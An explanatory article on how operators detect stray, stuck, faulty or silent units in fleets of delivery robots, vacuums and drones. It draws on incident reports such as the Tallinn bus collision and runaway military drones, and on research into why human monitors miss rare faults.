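# Monitoring Fleets of Autonomous Machines: How Stray and Faulty Units Are Detected

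## What does it mean for an autonomous machine to go astray?

Fleet monitoring means remotely tracking machines that move about unattended, such as delivery robots, driverless taxis, drones and cleaning machines. Each machine is a unit, and the organisation that runs the fleet is its operator. The operator's monitoring staff need to know where every unit is and whether it is doing its job, and they mostly have to learn this from data. Fleets are already large enough to make that hard. The analyst Dan Ives estimates in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* that roughly 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States, and the research firm Transforma Insights thinks that more than half a million could be operating worldwide by 2035.

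A unit is stray when it is outside its permitted area or off its assigned route, whether or not anyone knows it. For example, on Thursday 20 January 2022, a robot vacuum cleaning the reception area of a Travelodge hotel in Cambridge, England, failed to stop at the front door and drove out. The assistant manager wrote afterwards that these machines normally sense the raised lip at the entrance and turn round. Tidman (2022), in *Robot vacuum cleaner escapes Cambridge hotel*, quotes the manager as saying they noticed only after 15 minutes, by which time the machine "could have made it anywhere". Staff searched without success and appealed for help on social media. BBC News' *Robot vacuum cleaner escapes from Cambridge Travelodge* reports that a hotel cleaner tidying the front drive found it under a hedge on the Friday afternoon.

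Most reporters told this as a comic escape. A commentator in *MASA Presence* (2022), posted by ISPR, a research society that studies how people respond to technology, remarked that they were describing a routine malfunction in human terms. Neither the joking coverage nor much else on record explains the mechanism. Travelodge (2022) attributed the incident to a "technical glitch" in a jocular press release. Digital Trends left the cause open and identified the machine as a Roomba, a household brand, whereas Travelodge describes a custom-built model, one of 7,500 it was then distributing among 579 hotels.

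### How a machine without a map wanders

Another robot vacuum left a family home in Pori, Finland, in October 2026 while the owner was out with the dogs. The family searched for it but did not find it. After the newspaper Satakunnan Kansa reported the loss, reviewers at the Finnish technology site Dawn.fi gave an explanation they called very likely in *Tämän vuoksi robotti-imuri onnistui karkaamaan omistajaltaan Porissa*. Judging from the newspaper's photograph, they thought the machine was an old entry-level Roomba, probably the 620 model, which has no map, laser rangefinder or other means of recognising obstacles ahead.

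Such a machine drives straight until it hits something, turns by a largely random angle, and drives straight again. It repeats this until the battery falls below a set level, usually 30 per cent, then searches for a signal from its charging dock and follows it back. According to Dawn.fi, an outer door in Pori was open and one of the random turns pointed the machine at it. Outdoors, it kept driving straight until it hit the next obstacle and turned. It got too far from the house to pick up the dock's signal, so it could not follow the signal back when the battery ran low.

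Nobody recovered the machine, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the vacuum strayed without any part breaking. Staff who look only for faults in a unit's data will miss a working unit that has left through an open door. According to Dawn.fi, newer vacuums draw a map as they move. The map lets a vacuum estimate its position, which software can compare with a boundary.

### Four conditions that need different detectors

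A unit can be in the wrong place, behaving wrongly in the right place, stuck, or not communicating. These conditions overlap, and one often leads to another, but each leaves a different trace, so a detector built for one can miss the others completely.

To find a unit in the wrong place, the operator needs telemetry, which is the data a unit sends back about itself, such as its position, speed, battery level and error codes. Home robot vacuums also send telemetry. Fortune (2026) reported on a man who discovered that a set of servers gave him access to nearly 7,000 of these vacuums, with enough data to draw floor plans of their owners' homes. With position data, the operator can set up a geofence, a boundary in map coordinates that triggers an alarm or an automatic action when a unit crosses it. A phone uses a geofence to remind its owner to buy milk when they leave the office.

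NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* describes a cleaning robot that left its route and went outside during a company demonstration in Shanghai in November 2026. A geofence at the shop door would probably have caught it. A geofence would have been less useful for the robot in KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), because nobody can map the site of a police operation in advance.

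A geofence can't detect a fault in a unit that stays inside its permitted area. In February 2021, a software update left Roomba vacuums spinning in circles, bumping into furniture and leaving their docks at a diagonal, according to The New Daily's *Attack of the 'drunken' Roomba* (2021). One owner filmed a machine that tried for more than 15 minutes to return to its dock, then stopped when its battery ran low. It never left the owner's home. Detecting this kind of fault takes an anomaly detector, which is software that raises an alarm when a unit's data differ enough from what is expected. Banks use one when they text a customer about a card payment in a country the customer has never visited.

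It is difficult to decide what counts as "enough". If the operator sets the threshold low, the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal checks on which the detector wrongly raises an alarm, goes up. The Roomba update was also a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units, or several safeguards, at the same time. If the operator's software had compared each vacuum with others on the same update, it might have classified the spinning as normal.

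A stuck unit can look healthy by both tests. Blu Radio's *Robots de entrega de comida luchan por subir una acera* describes a video of two delivery robots in Turku, Finland, that drove at a kerb for several minutes in April 2026 until passers-by helped them up. Their position was presumably acceptable and their wheels were turning, but they were making no progress. The useful check therefore compares the distance a unit has covered with the distance it should have covered by now. That check needs to take account of the task, because a robot waiting for a green light or for a restaurant to hand over an order also stands still. Some stuck units cannot free themselves however long the operator waits. The Business Times describes a delivery robot that lay face down on a Los Angeles pavement, unable to right itself, until a stranger set it back on its wheels.

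Monitoring systems detect a silent unit by the absence of its messages. The usual method is the heartbeat, a short message that a unit sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running and connected. The content of the message hardly matters, and the system responds when one doesn't arrive on time. Lost link is the state in which a unit and its operator can no longer exchange messages.

An operator cannot tell from silence alone what has happened to a unit. The battery may be flat, the unit may have driven out of radio coverage, or the fault may lie at the operator's own end. Neato vacuums went silent without being faulty when the German company Vorwerk switched off the servers behind them. The machines lost their stored maps and their owners could no longer control them by phone, according to Dawn.fi's *Neaton robotti-imureiden omistajille hyvitystarjous, joka koskee Suomeakin* (2026),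 but people went on using them to clean floors. A heartbeat monitor in Vorwerk's position would have shown the whole fleet as dead.

Whichever condition a unit is in, the operator's response depends largely on knowing where it is. If staff can see that it is in the wrong place, they can send someone there or order it back. If they have no position, they must search. The Cambridge staff evidently had no position for the vacuum, since they went looking for it and then asked the public. When a unit has just gone silent, staff can at least start from its last reported position. A unit that reports a false position inside its permitted area is in a way worse than a silent one, because the map looks right and nobody goes to look for it.

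### From onset to recovery

An incident has five stages. Onset is when the unit develops a fault or begins to stray. Detection is when the operator learns that something is wrong, and diagnosis is finding out what. Intervention is the action that staff or the unit itself takes in response, and recovery is complete when the unit is back in service or safely out of the way.

In Cambridge, onset was when the vacuum failed to react to the lip of the door, or earlier if the glitch began before then. Detection came about 15 minutes later, when the assistant manager noticed the machine was gone. The only public diagnosis was a "technical glitch". The intervention failed, and recovery came the next day by luck. Travelodge says the vacuum was then rebooted and recharged.

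The detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the moment the operator learns of it. If an office fridge fails on Friday evening and someone finds warm milk on Monday morning, the detection delay is about two and a half days. Until the operator learns of the fault, only the unit itself can respond, which is why so much of the engineering goes into shortening the delay.

One way to shorten it is to have the unit request help. Guidance from AVSC (2023), a consortium that writes best practice for automated vehicles, describes vehicles that send a request to a remote person when they meet conditions they were not designed to handle. This works only when the vehicle's software detects the problem. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says the danger is a vehicle that should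 have requested help but did not, because its software misread the situation and did not detect the error. Otherwise, people have to notice the problem. In the Finnish town of Porvoo, where a street-sweeping robot started work in August 2026, staff watch it remotely by camera, and residents who see it in trouble can send the control room a WhatsApp message, according to Dawn.fi's *Suomalaista robottitekniikkaa kaduille* (2026).

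People can notice that a machine seems to be behaving abnormally without knowing why. When a delivery robot in Moscow rolled along behind an elderly woman who had begun to run, onlookers could tell that something was odd, but it was unclear from the reports behind Kikar HaShabbat's *מרדף ברחובות* whether the robot had a navigation fault, had misidentified her or was simply following its planned route. The right intervention depends on the cause. Staff would need to stop a robot with a navigation fault but could leave it alone if it was following its planned route.

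The industry distinguishes two ways for remote staff to intervene. In remote assistance, a person advises a unit, which keeps control of its own movement. In remote driving, a person directly steers, brakes or accelerates the unit. SAE International, the engineering body whose standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, does not count remote driving as automated driving, as Open Road Law Blog (2021) explains. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, so a remote assistant can propose a new route but is not expected to brake for a pedestrian.

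Whether people drive the robots remotely or step in only when needed also affects detection. According to *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026), the delivery company Coco once had people drive its robots remotely for the whole trip, while supervisors at most companies now step in only when needed. A person steering a robot will usually notice quickly that it has stopped responding, but a supervisor who steps in on request depends on something else to raise the alarm.

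The unit can also intervene by putting itself in a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state it can reach unaided, such as parked at the roadside. A driver who pulls on to the hard shoulder with a failing tyre does the same thing. Definitions vary. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) requires a "stable, stopped condition", and gives mechanical breakdown and departure from the conditions the system was designed for as reasons to seek one. The SAE definition restated in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) refers only to a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous, with some justification. Monitoring staff see a speed of zero whether a unit has parked itself deliberately or is stuck, so the unit has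 to report why it stopped.

### The arithmetic of delay

If a unit moves at speed *v* for a time *t* after its last known position, it can be at most *d* = *vt* from that position. If its direction is unknown, the search area is a circle of that radius, *A* = π(*vt*)². Doubling either the time or the speed therefore quadruples the area to search.

At a reasonable assumed speed of 0.3 metres per second, the hotel vacuum would travel 270 metres in fifteen minutes, giving a search area of about 0.23 square kilometres. The Porvoo sweeper, with a top speed of about 4 km/h, would cover a kilometre in the same time. A unit on the road at 32 km/h would cover 8 kilometres, and the search area would be about 200 square kilometres.

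| Unit | After 1 minute | After 15 minutes | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel vacuum, assumed 0.3 m/s | 18 m; 0.001 km² | 270 m; 0.23 km² | 1.1 km; 3.7 km² |
| Street sweeper, 4 km/h | 67 m; 0.014 km² | 1 km; 3.1 km² | 4 km; 50 km² |
| Road-going unit, assumed 32 km/h | 530 m; 0.9 km² | 8 km; 200 km² | 32 km; 3,200 km² |

These figures are upper limits because they assume straight, unobstructed travel at constant speed. Walls, kerbs and hedges shorten the real distance, streets confine a road vehicle to a small part of the circle, and the circle stops growing when the battery runs out. The real distance is much shorter for a machine that bumps and turns like the one in Pori. If it travels in straight legs of length *ℓ* and takes a new random direction after each, its typical distance from the start is only about √(*ℓvt*). With 3-metre legs, as in a furnished room, that is 28 metres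 after a quarter of an hour instead of 270, and the area grows in proportion to the delay rather than to its square. On open ground the legs are longer, and the straight-line figure is the better estimate.

The Cambridge vacuum probably ended up well within its 270 metres, since the person who found it was working on the hotel's front drive. The staff had no way of knowing this when they began searching, and they missed it.

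This calculation counts time from when the unit's position was last known, which may not be when the fault began. Each regular position report restarts the count. A road-going unit that travels at 32 km/h and reports every ten seconds can be at most 90 metres from its last reported position when the next report fails to arrive, provided that a person or software acts on the missing report at once.

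## Who notices when a machine strays, and how late?

On streets and pavements, the first person to notice that a machine has gone wrong is often an outsider, such as a bus driver or police officer. With aircraft, it is more often the controllers, who know immediately that they have lost the radio link but may then not know where the aircraft is going. These patterns come from a handful of published cases, which are probably not typical.

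### On the street

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove on to a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, causing several standing passengers to fall, but the bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, from the public broadcaster's ERR News, reports that the municipal bus company, Tallinn Transport (TLT), put the number of injured at up to nine. The robot, developed by Starship Technologies, was making deliveries for the company Bolt. TLT stressed that the bus driver and other road users had seen it coming, according to ERR's *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, so people in the street noticed the error before anyone at Starship could have.

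El Cronista reports Starship's explanation that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot's software. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from where the robot stood, and its light sensor was not working properly. If this is right, the software had registered no error when the robot entered the crossing, so nothing triggered a request for help, which is the failure Koopman warned about. The collision was the first event that could prompt a message to staff.

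The two companies disagree about what happened next. Andrei Novikov, a TLT board member, said the robot "fled, if you can put it that way" after the collision. ERR News reported that it was gone before the police arrived. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that the robot contacted a back-office team, whose task was to move it off the road, and then waited at the kerb. He said it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes.

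In both accounts, the robot drove away from the point of impact, and Aaviksoo did not claim that it was still there when the police came. He said that Starship had detected no police or rescue vehicles. The accounts still differ on how far the robot went at first and whether staff were directing it. Starship told ERR News that it would share its findings with the police and the public after completing its investigation.

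The detection delay depends on when the robot contacted support. El Cronista reports that the robot stood at the scene for about ten minutes before contacting support, which would make the delay about ten minutes. ERR News reports that the robot contacted support first, so the delay may have been only moments. The ERR News version is better supported because it quotes Aaviksoo directly.

Even on that version, Starship's staff apparently learned of the collision but not that anyone was hurt. Aaviksoo said the situation looked clear to them because the bus had left. But it had left because no passenger asked for an ambulance and the driver and TLT's control centre did not want to block rush-hour traffic. A passenger complained to TLT about their health only later. Estonian rules require a robot's operator to notify the emergency services if the operator can recognise, for example through a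 camera, that someone has been injured. A camera on a small robot at the kerb is unlikely to show people who have fallen inside a bus.

Aaviksoo also said that staff do not watch the robots constantly, and called constant monitoring "simply not physically possible or economically sustainable" with several thousand of them around the world. ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi* adds that no robot has its own human monitor. Starship therefore depends largely on the robot to make contact. During its investigation, Starship changed its delivery route to avoid the junction, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026).

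An earlier collision in Tallinn, on 22 April 2020, was less disputed. A delivery robot waiting at a corner drove into the side of a bus that was already turning. The driver told Rus.Postimees, the Russian-language edition of an Estonian newspaper, that he called out TLT's emergency service and that a representative of the robot's company also came. He said the representative first claimed this could not happen, but after watching the camera footage accepted that the robot had hit the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the scratched robot continued its trip.

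On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were the first to notice that Dot, a delivery robot run by the American company DoorDash, had strayed. They were investigating a possible weapons incident when it drove towards their perimeter. Officers ordered it to turn round, but it kept going, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*. Klebanov (2025), in *Meet Dot*, gives its weight as 350 pounds (about 160 kg), so an officer could not simply carry it away. With nobody from DoorDash present, the police had to contact the company, which sent a technician to remove the robot (Geo News, 2026).

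In a statement quoted by Natalie Moritz, a legal writer at FindLaw, DoorDash said that its robot, Dot, "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely while the authorities managed the scene. This does not contradict the police account, since the robot could have driven into the police cordon and then stopped. If it was designed to stop there, its data may have looked normal to DoorDash's staff, and an anomaly detector would probably not have raised an alarm. The reports do not include the time between the robot's arrival and the call to DoorDash, or whether the company had already noticed anything.

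### In the air

Controllers usually notice quickly when they lose control of an aircraft, because it stops responding to commands or its data stop arriving. On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Hellcat, a wartime fighter converted into a radio-controlled missile target, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. It was supposed to stay over the Pacific, but it did not respond to the ground controls and turned towards Los Angeles. Within minutes the Navy called for two fighter jets to shoot it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Battle of Palmdale*.

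The jets fired 208 rockets at the drone, and all of them missed. Alan Pollack, president of the local historical society, writes in Cougar News that the rockets hit houses and a car and started brush fires that needed 500 firefighters. He puts the burned area at roughly 2 square kilometres, though nobody was injured. The drone then ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert east of Palmdale. Its receiver or the ground transmitter had probably failed. Detection was almost immediate, but it helped little because the controllers had no second way to command the aircraft.

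In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The link failed on 2 August, about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). This was not in itself alarming, because the helicopter's software was supposed to bring it back to base. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy commander as saying that this "did not happen as planned". The Navy blamed a software anomaly.

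The helicopter flew 23 miles (37 km) north and north-west into restricted airspace, according to a Navy captain's statement in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The operators switched to another ground control station and regained control. This took about 20 minutes, and the helicopter was then about 40 miles (64 km) from Washington, a Navy spokesman told CBS News in *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

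The controllers knew that the link was down. They received nothing from the helicopter during those 20 minutes, so they could not have learned from its telemetry that it was flying the wrong way, but someone with radar could have seen this. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), citing CNN, reports that the intrusion alerted the North American air defence command and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The Navy's spokesman said that the FAA had been told whose aircraft it was and was monitoring it. None of these accounts gives the time when the controllers realised that the helicopter was not returning.

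In 2017 the US Army misjudged what had happened to a drone it had lost contact with. On 31 January soldiers at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, launched an RQ-7B Shadow, a 450-pound (about 200 kg) surveillance drone, and lost the link soon afterwards. They searched the area and found nothing. Two days after the launch, the base wrote on Facebook that if the drone had crashed, it had very likely "disintegrated upon impact" (KTAR News, *Army drone disappears during training flight at Arizona base*, 2017). On 9 February a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado.

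The fullest account is Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*. According to the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer organisation whose radar analysts trace missing aircraft, the Shadow disappeared from radar after about five hours and ten minutes, some 400 miles (640 km) into its flight, which implies an average speed of about 125 km/h. It flew another 232 miles (370 km) to Evergreen. At the same speed, the whole flight would have taken a little over eight hours. The Shadow can stay up for nine, so it had enough fuel.

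The Army greatly narrowed its search by assuming that the drone was nearby. An aircraft flying at 125 km/h for nine hours can be anywhere within about 1,100 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 4 million square kilometres, or roughly half the contiguous United States. That area is too large to search on foot, but radar had recorded most of the route. The published accounts do not say whether anyone examined the radar record while the Army still believed that the drone had crashed near the base.

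They also do not establish the cause. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on unmanned systems, told Stars and Stripes that the Shadow's programmed return may have failed and that it probably kept flying in the direction it was last pointed. The second suggestion fits the radar track poorly, since the drone flew east and then turned sharply north after crossing into New Mexico. Strong winds from the south-west may have helped carry it to Colorado.

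Two losses of larger aircraft in the same year show how little an operator may learn after the link fails. In May an MQ-9 Reaper lost its downlink, which carries data to the ground, on final approach to an airfield. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the crew shut off the uplink about a minute later so that the aircraft would fly its stored emergency route. That route came from the previous control station and led away from the airfield. The Reaper followed it with its downlink transmitters off and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. Air Combat Command, which released the findings, says that the aircraft ran out of fuel and that searchers recovered no wreckage.

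In September 2017, a crew lost the satellite link to an MQ-1B Predator about 16 hours into a mission and never regained it. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* reports that Air Force investigators could not say why. They still did not know where the aircraft was when they released their report, according to Defense Daily's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report*.

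### When nothing was wrong

Outsiders also report machines that are working properly. In May 2022 the history professor Matthew McCormack was cycling through Lings Wood, a nature reserve in Northampton, England, when he saw a delivery robot driving alone along the path. He posted a photograph, describing the robot as lost in the woods. Many people sympathised with it, and Tangermann reported it as apparently lost in *Sad Delivery Robot Gets Lost In The Woods*. According to My Modern Met, Starship then said that the robot had been taking groceries to a customer and that the path was part of its route.

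No independent source confirms Starship's statement, but the company was in a position to know. A cyclist can see that a robot is somewhere unexpected, but can't see its permitted area or assigned route. In Tallinn and Chandler, however, witnesses could see that the robot was breaking a rule, because there was a red light in one case and a police cordon in the other.

This limits how far an operator can rely on the public. Starship said at the time that its robots completed 10,000 to 15,000 deliveries a day. If one delivery in a thousand looked odd enough for a passer-by to report, the company would receive 10 to 15 reports a day, even if no robot was lost. Staff could dismiss most of them by checking the robot's position on a map. They could not do this if the robot had stopped sending its position or was sending a wrong one, and those are the robots they most need to hear about.

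### The cases compared

The table gives the detection delay and separates it from the time until the operator knew where the machine was.

| Case | Who noticed first | By what sign | How long until the operator knew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellcat target drone, California, 1956 | Ground controllers | No response to radio commands | Minutes | Fuel ran out and it crashed |
| Fire Scout, Maryland, 2010 | Controllers | Lost link | Lost link: apparently at once. Wrong course: not reported | Control regained from another ground station after about 20 minutes |
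| Shadow, Arizona, 2017 | Ground crew | Lost link | Lost link: apparently at once. Location: nine days | Crashed in Colorado, where a hiker found it |
| MQ-9 Reaper, May 2017 | Ground crew | Lost downlink | Within about a minute. Crash site: not reported | Fuel ran out and it crashed |
| MQ-1B Predator, September 2017 | Aircrew | Lost satellite link | Not reported. Location: still unknown when the report came out | Crashed |
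| Delivery robot, Tallinn, 2020 | Bus driver | Collision | Not reported | Robot continued its trip |
| Delivery robot, Northampton, 2022 | Cyclist | Robot alone on a woodland path | No fault, according to the company | Nothing to end |
| Dot, Chandler, June 2026 | Police officers | Entered the scene and ignored orders | Not reported | Company technician removed it |
| Delivery robot, Tallinn, October 2026 | Bus driver and other road users | Robot on the crossing at a red light | Moments or about ten minutes after the collision, depending on the account | Moved to the kerb, then left |

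Most of the gaps in the fourth column are in the ground cases. Reporters describe what witnesses saw, and witnesses do not know when a fault began or when a message reached the operator's office. The Cambridge hotel vacuum is unusual because it has a stated delay of 15 minutes, which is known because a hotel employee noticed it was missing.

The aircraft cases give more timing data but show a different weakness. A prompt lost-link alarm is of limited value if controllers then assume that the aircraft has turned for home or crashed nearby. The Navy in 2010 and the Army in 2017 each lost the link to an aircraft that then did not do what they expected. To find that out, they needed position data that did not depend on the broken link, such as radar data.

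### What the cases leave out

The table cannot show whether strangers find most stray ground machines, since a case usually becomes public because an outsider saw it and someone got hurt, took a video or found it funny. If monitoring staff notice within 30 seconds that a robot has taken a wrong turn and send it back, newspapers have nothing to report. Suppose 1,000 robots stray in a year, staff recover 990 of them, and strangers find the other ten and tell reporters about five. Every case in the press would then involve a stranger, although strangers had found only 1 per cent of the robots.

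The military cases are less affected by this bias. The Reaper and Predator losses are on record because the Air Force investigated them and released its findings, even though no member of the public seems to have seen either aircraft crash. In both cases the crew noticed first. A fuller record of ground machines might include more cases in which staff noticed first, though a crew assigned to one aircraft is in a very different position from staff responsible for many robots.

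Case reports describe only some of the strays, and they also leave out how long the units operated, so they don't show how often units stray. That rate is the number of strays divided by the number of unit-hours, where one unit-hour is one unit operating for one hour. Ten strays would be alarming in a thousand unit-hours but not in a hundred million.

The Fire Scout is a partial exception. FlightGlobal reports that the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and the Navy's spokesman told CBS News that nothing similar had happened before. That suggests about one such event per 1,000 flight hours, but a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. Under the Poisson model commonly used for rare events, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one event in 180 hours to one in 40,000.

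Regulators' figures add little information. After the Tallinn collision, Maria Pashkevich, head of road safety at Estonia's Transport Administration, told ERR News that the agency's database contained no delivery robot accidents in which people were hurt. She added that such accidents may still have happened, because people may not have reported all of them to the police.

San Francisco had the same difficulty with driverless taxis in 2023. City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists the number that had stopped unexpectedly in the city as "SF doesn't know", because the operators did not disclose it. The city did collect incident reports, and SFCTA (2023), the county's transport authority, showed that these rose up to April 2023. SFCTA also noted that the data the state required from operators included none of these incidents. The rise in reports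 may partly reflect more cars on the road or more people willing to complain.

In California, data on driverless taxis' hours and miles are easier to obtain than data on their failures. Operators must report the distance each car covers in passenger service and the time it waits between trips to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), according to its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. But the CPUC acknowledged during its rulemaking that neither of its two programmes then required detailed information about cars that stopped when they should have been moving.

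California DMV's *Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires manufacturers that deploy driverless vehicles to send the Department of Motor Vehicles a quarterly summary of vehicle immobilisations. The department also announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that it would collect data on system failures and miles travelled. Together these figures could give the first usable rate for stuck cars. They may be less useful for tracking stray ones, because a car that leaves its permitted area and keeps driving is not immobilised, and manufacturers can only report the events they know about.

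A better count requires monitoring that doesn't depend on pilots or operators reporting their own intrusions. The authorities were already watching Washington's restricted airspace in this way, so the FAA could count the aircraft that strayed into it. CBS News, citing FAA figures, reported in 2010 that aircraft of all kinds had entered the zone about twice a day since the attacks of September 2001. No public body watches pavements for stray delivery robots in the same way, so the operators' own logs are probably the most complete record of them.

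## How well do people notice faults by watching?

Starship says it cannot afford to have someone watch every robot all the time. An operator that could would still miss faults, because even attentive, trained people overlook a surprising share of the rare events they are watching for. Psychologists have measured this since the 1940s.

### Attention over a long watch

The Royal Air Force asked the British psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. In the experiment he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a plain clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one step every second. About a dozen times every half hour it jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key.

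After 30 minutes, participants were detecting about 10 per cent fewer of the double jumps. Their performance kept falling, though more slowly, until the end of the session. A telephone call midway through restored it for a time, so tired eyes cannot fully explain the decline.

Monitoring staff also wait for something that seldom happens. But a double jump is over in a moment, whereas a robot that has tipped over is still lying there when someone next looks. For many fleet faults, a lapse of attention therefore delays detection rather than preventing it.

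An experiment for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, in the late 1970s used a task closer to watching a fleet dashboard. Twenty-six men and 26 women each spent two hours watching a simulation of a highly automated air traffic display. It always showed 16 targets labelled with letters and numbers, and ten times in each half hour one label changed in a specified way. Participants took significantly longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

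Events were far more frequent in both experiments than in a well-run fleet. If each unit goes astray once in 1,000 hours and one person watches ten units, that person will have one stray to notice in every 100 hours of watching, or about one every two and a half working weeks. Mackworth's participants had a signal to detect roughly every two and a half minutes.

### Why people miss rare things

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, much like an X-ray of a suitcase. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

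Part of this is a sensible response to the odds. Suppose each picture gives the observer an impression of some strength, and the observer says "yes" to anything above a cut-off. Suppose also that the strengths follow one bell curve for pictures with a tool and another for pictures without one, and that the "tool" average is three standard deviations higher. The observer makes the fewest errors by putting the cut-off where the height of the "tool" curve divided by the height of the "no tool" curve equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of pictures that contain a tool.

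If *p* is one half, this ratio is 1 and the cut-off lies midway between the two averages, so the observer misses 7 per cent of the tools. If *p* is one in a hundred, the ratio is 99 and the cut-off moves to just above the average for pictures with a tool. The observer then misses about half of the tools, but false alarms fall from 7 per cent of the empty pictures to roughly one in 800.

This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but in a fleet they seldom are. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off is back in the middle, and staff should accept many more false alarms. An operator that reprimands staff for every needless call-out pushes the cut-off the wrong way, towards more misses.

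People also search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything. The usual explanation, as Cox (2026) summarises it in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that they become more cautious about saying "yes" and give up sooner on each picture. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second part with eye-movement recordings, which show that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that some misses occur because people press the "nothing there" key too soon out of habit, and that they catch some of these slips if they can correct their last answer.

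In these experiments the picture stays on the screen until the observer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older vigilance experiments such as Mackworth's, where the signal soon disappears. Searching still pictures is more like opening the camera views of one unit after another than watching a live map, but the effect of rarity also appears in moving displays. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes it there to how much evidence about an object must accumulate before a person responds to it, rather than to giving up early. If that is right, telling staff to look for longer would not help much with a live map.

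Trained observers still miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40 per cent or more for untrained observers in some experiments, up to 30 per cent for radiologists and up to 95 per cent for airport baggage screeners. The professional figures do not isolate the effect of rarity, because a tumour or a well-hidden weapon would be hard to find even if it were common. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were more likely to miss targets when they became rarer, and others that found the same effect in drivers watching for road hazards.

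The most worrying result for fleets comes from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these very rare items 27 per cent of the time, but found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Their performance depended on how common each kind of item was, not only on how often they found something illegal. Staff who deal with stuck robots every day may likewise overlook the rare robot that reports a false position.

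The effect did not appear in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, where neither experts nor novices missed more of the rarer lesions. According to the paper, this was probably because the task was fairly easy and people made few errors of any kind. So if a monitoring screen makes faults stand out clearly, people may not miss rare ones much more often than common ones.

Attempts to remove the effect through training or changes in procedure have mostly been disappointing. Wolfe and others later tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that improved detection was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

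In the 2026 experiments with probe trials, researchers tested a similar idea by scattering searches with a known target through the session and giving feedback after each one. This reduced misses. When there were two kinds of rare target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the probes. An operator could copy this by showing staff simulated faults during a shift. The drills would probably help staff notice the faults they included, but do little for a fault that nobody had thought of.

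### Many screens at once

Security guards had too many screens to watch long before robot fleets existed. In 1973 the psychologists Tickner and Poulton asked people to watch pictures from several prison cameras at once and report suspicious events. They detected 83 per cent of the events with four monitors and 84 per cent with nine, but only 64 per cent with 16. A 1997 study of town-centre cameras also found that people detected fewer targets when they watched more scenes.

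This experiment is the classic one that most resembles staff watching robots by camera, as they do in Porvoo. It can't be used to work out how many robots one person can safely watch, because the picture from a fixed prison camera is mostly still, while the whole picture from a moving robot changes constantly. The participants also knew they were being tested, so they probably concentrated harder than they would on an ordinary night shift. The review *See no evil* reports that staff in real camera control rooms complain of information overload, distraction and long shifts.

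Companies that sell surveillance software often quote a much more dramatic figure, that a person watching video misses up to 95 per cent of the activity on screen after 22 minutes. No known experiment produced this number. Security Buyer's *Editor's view* gives the loss as "over 90%" after 20 minutes and attributes it to unnamed research "quoted extensively on the web".

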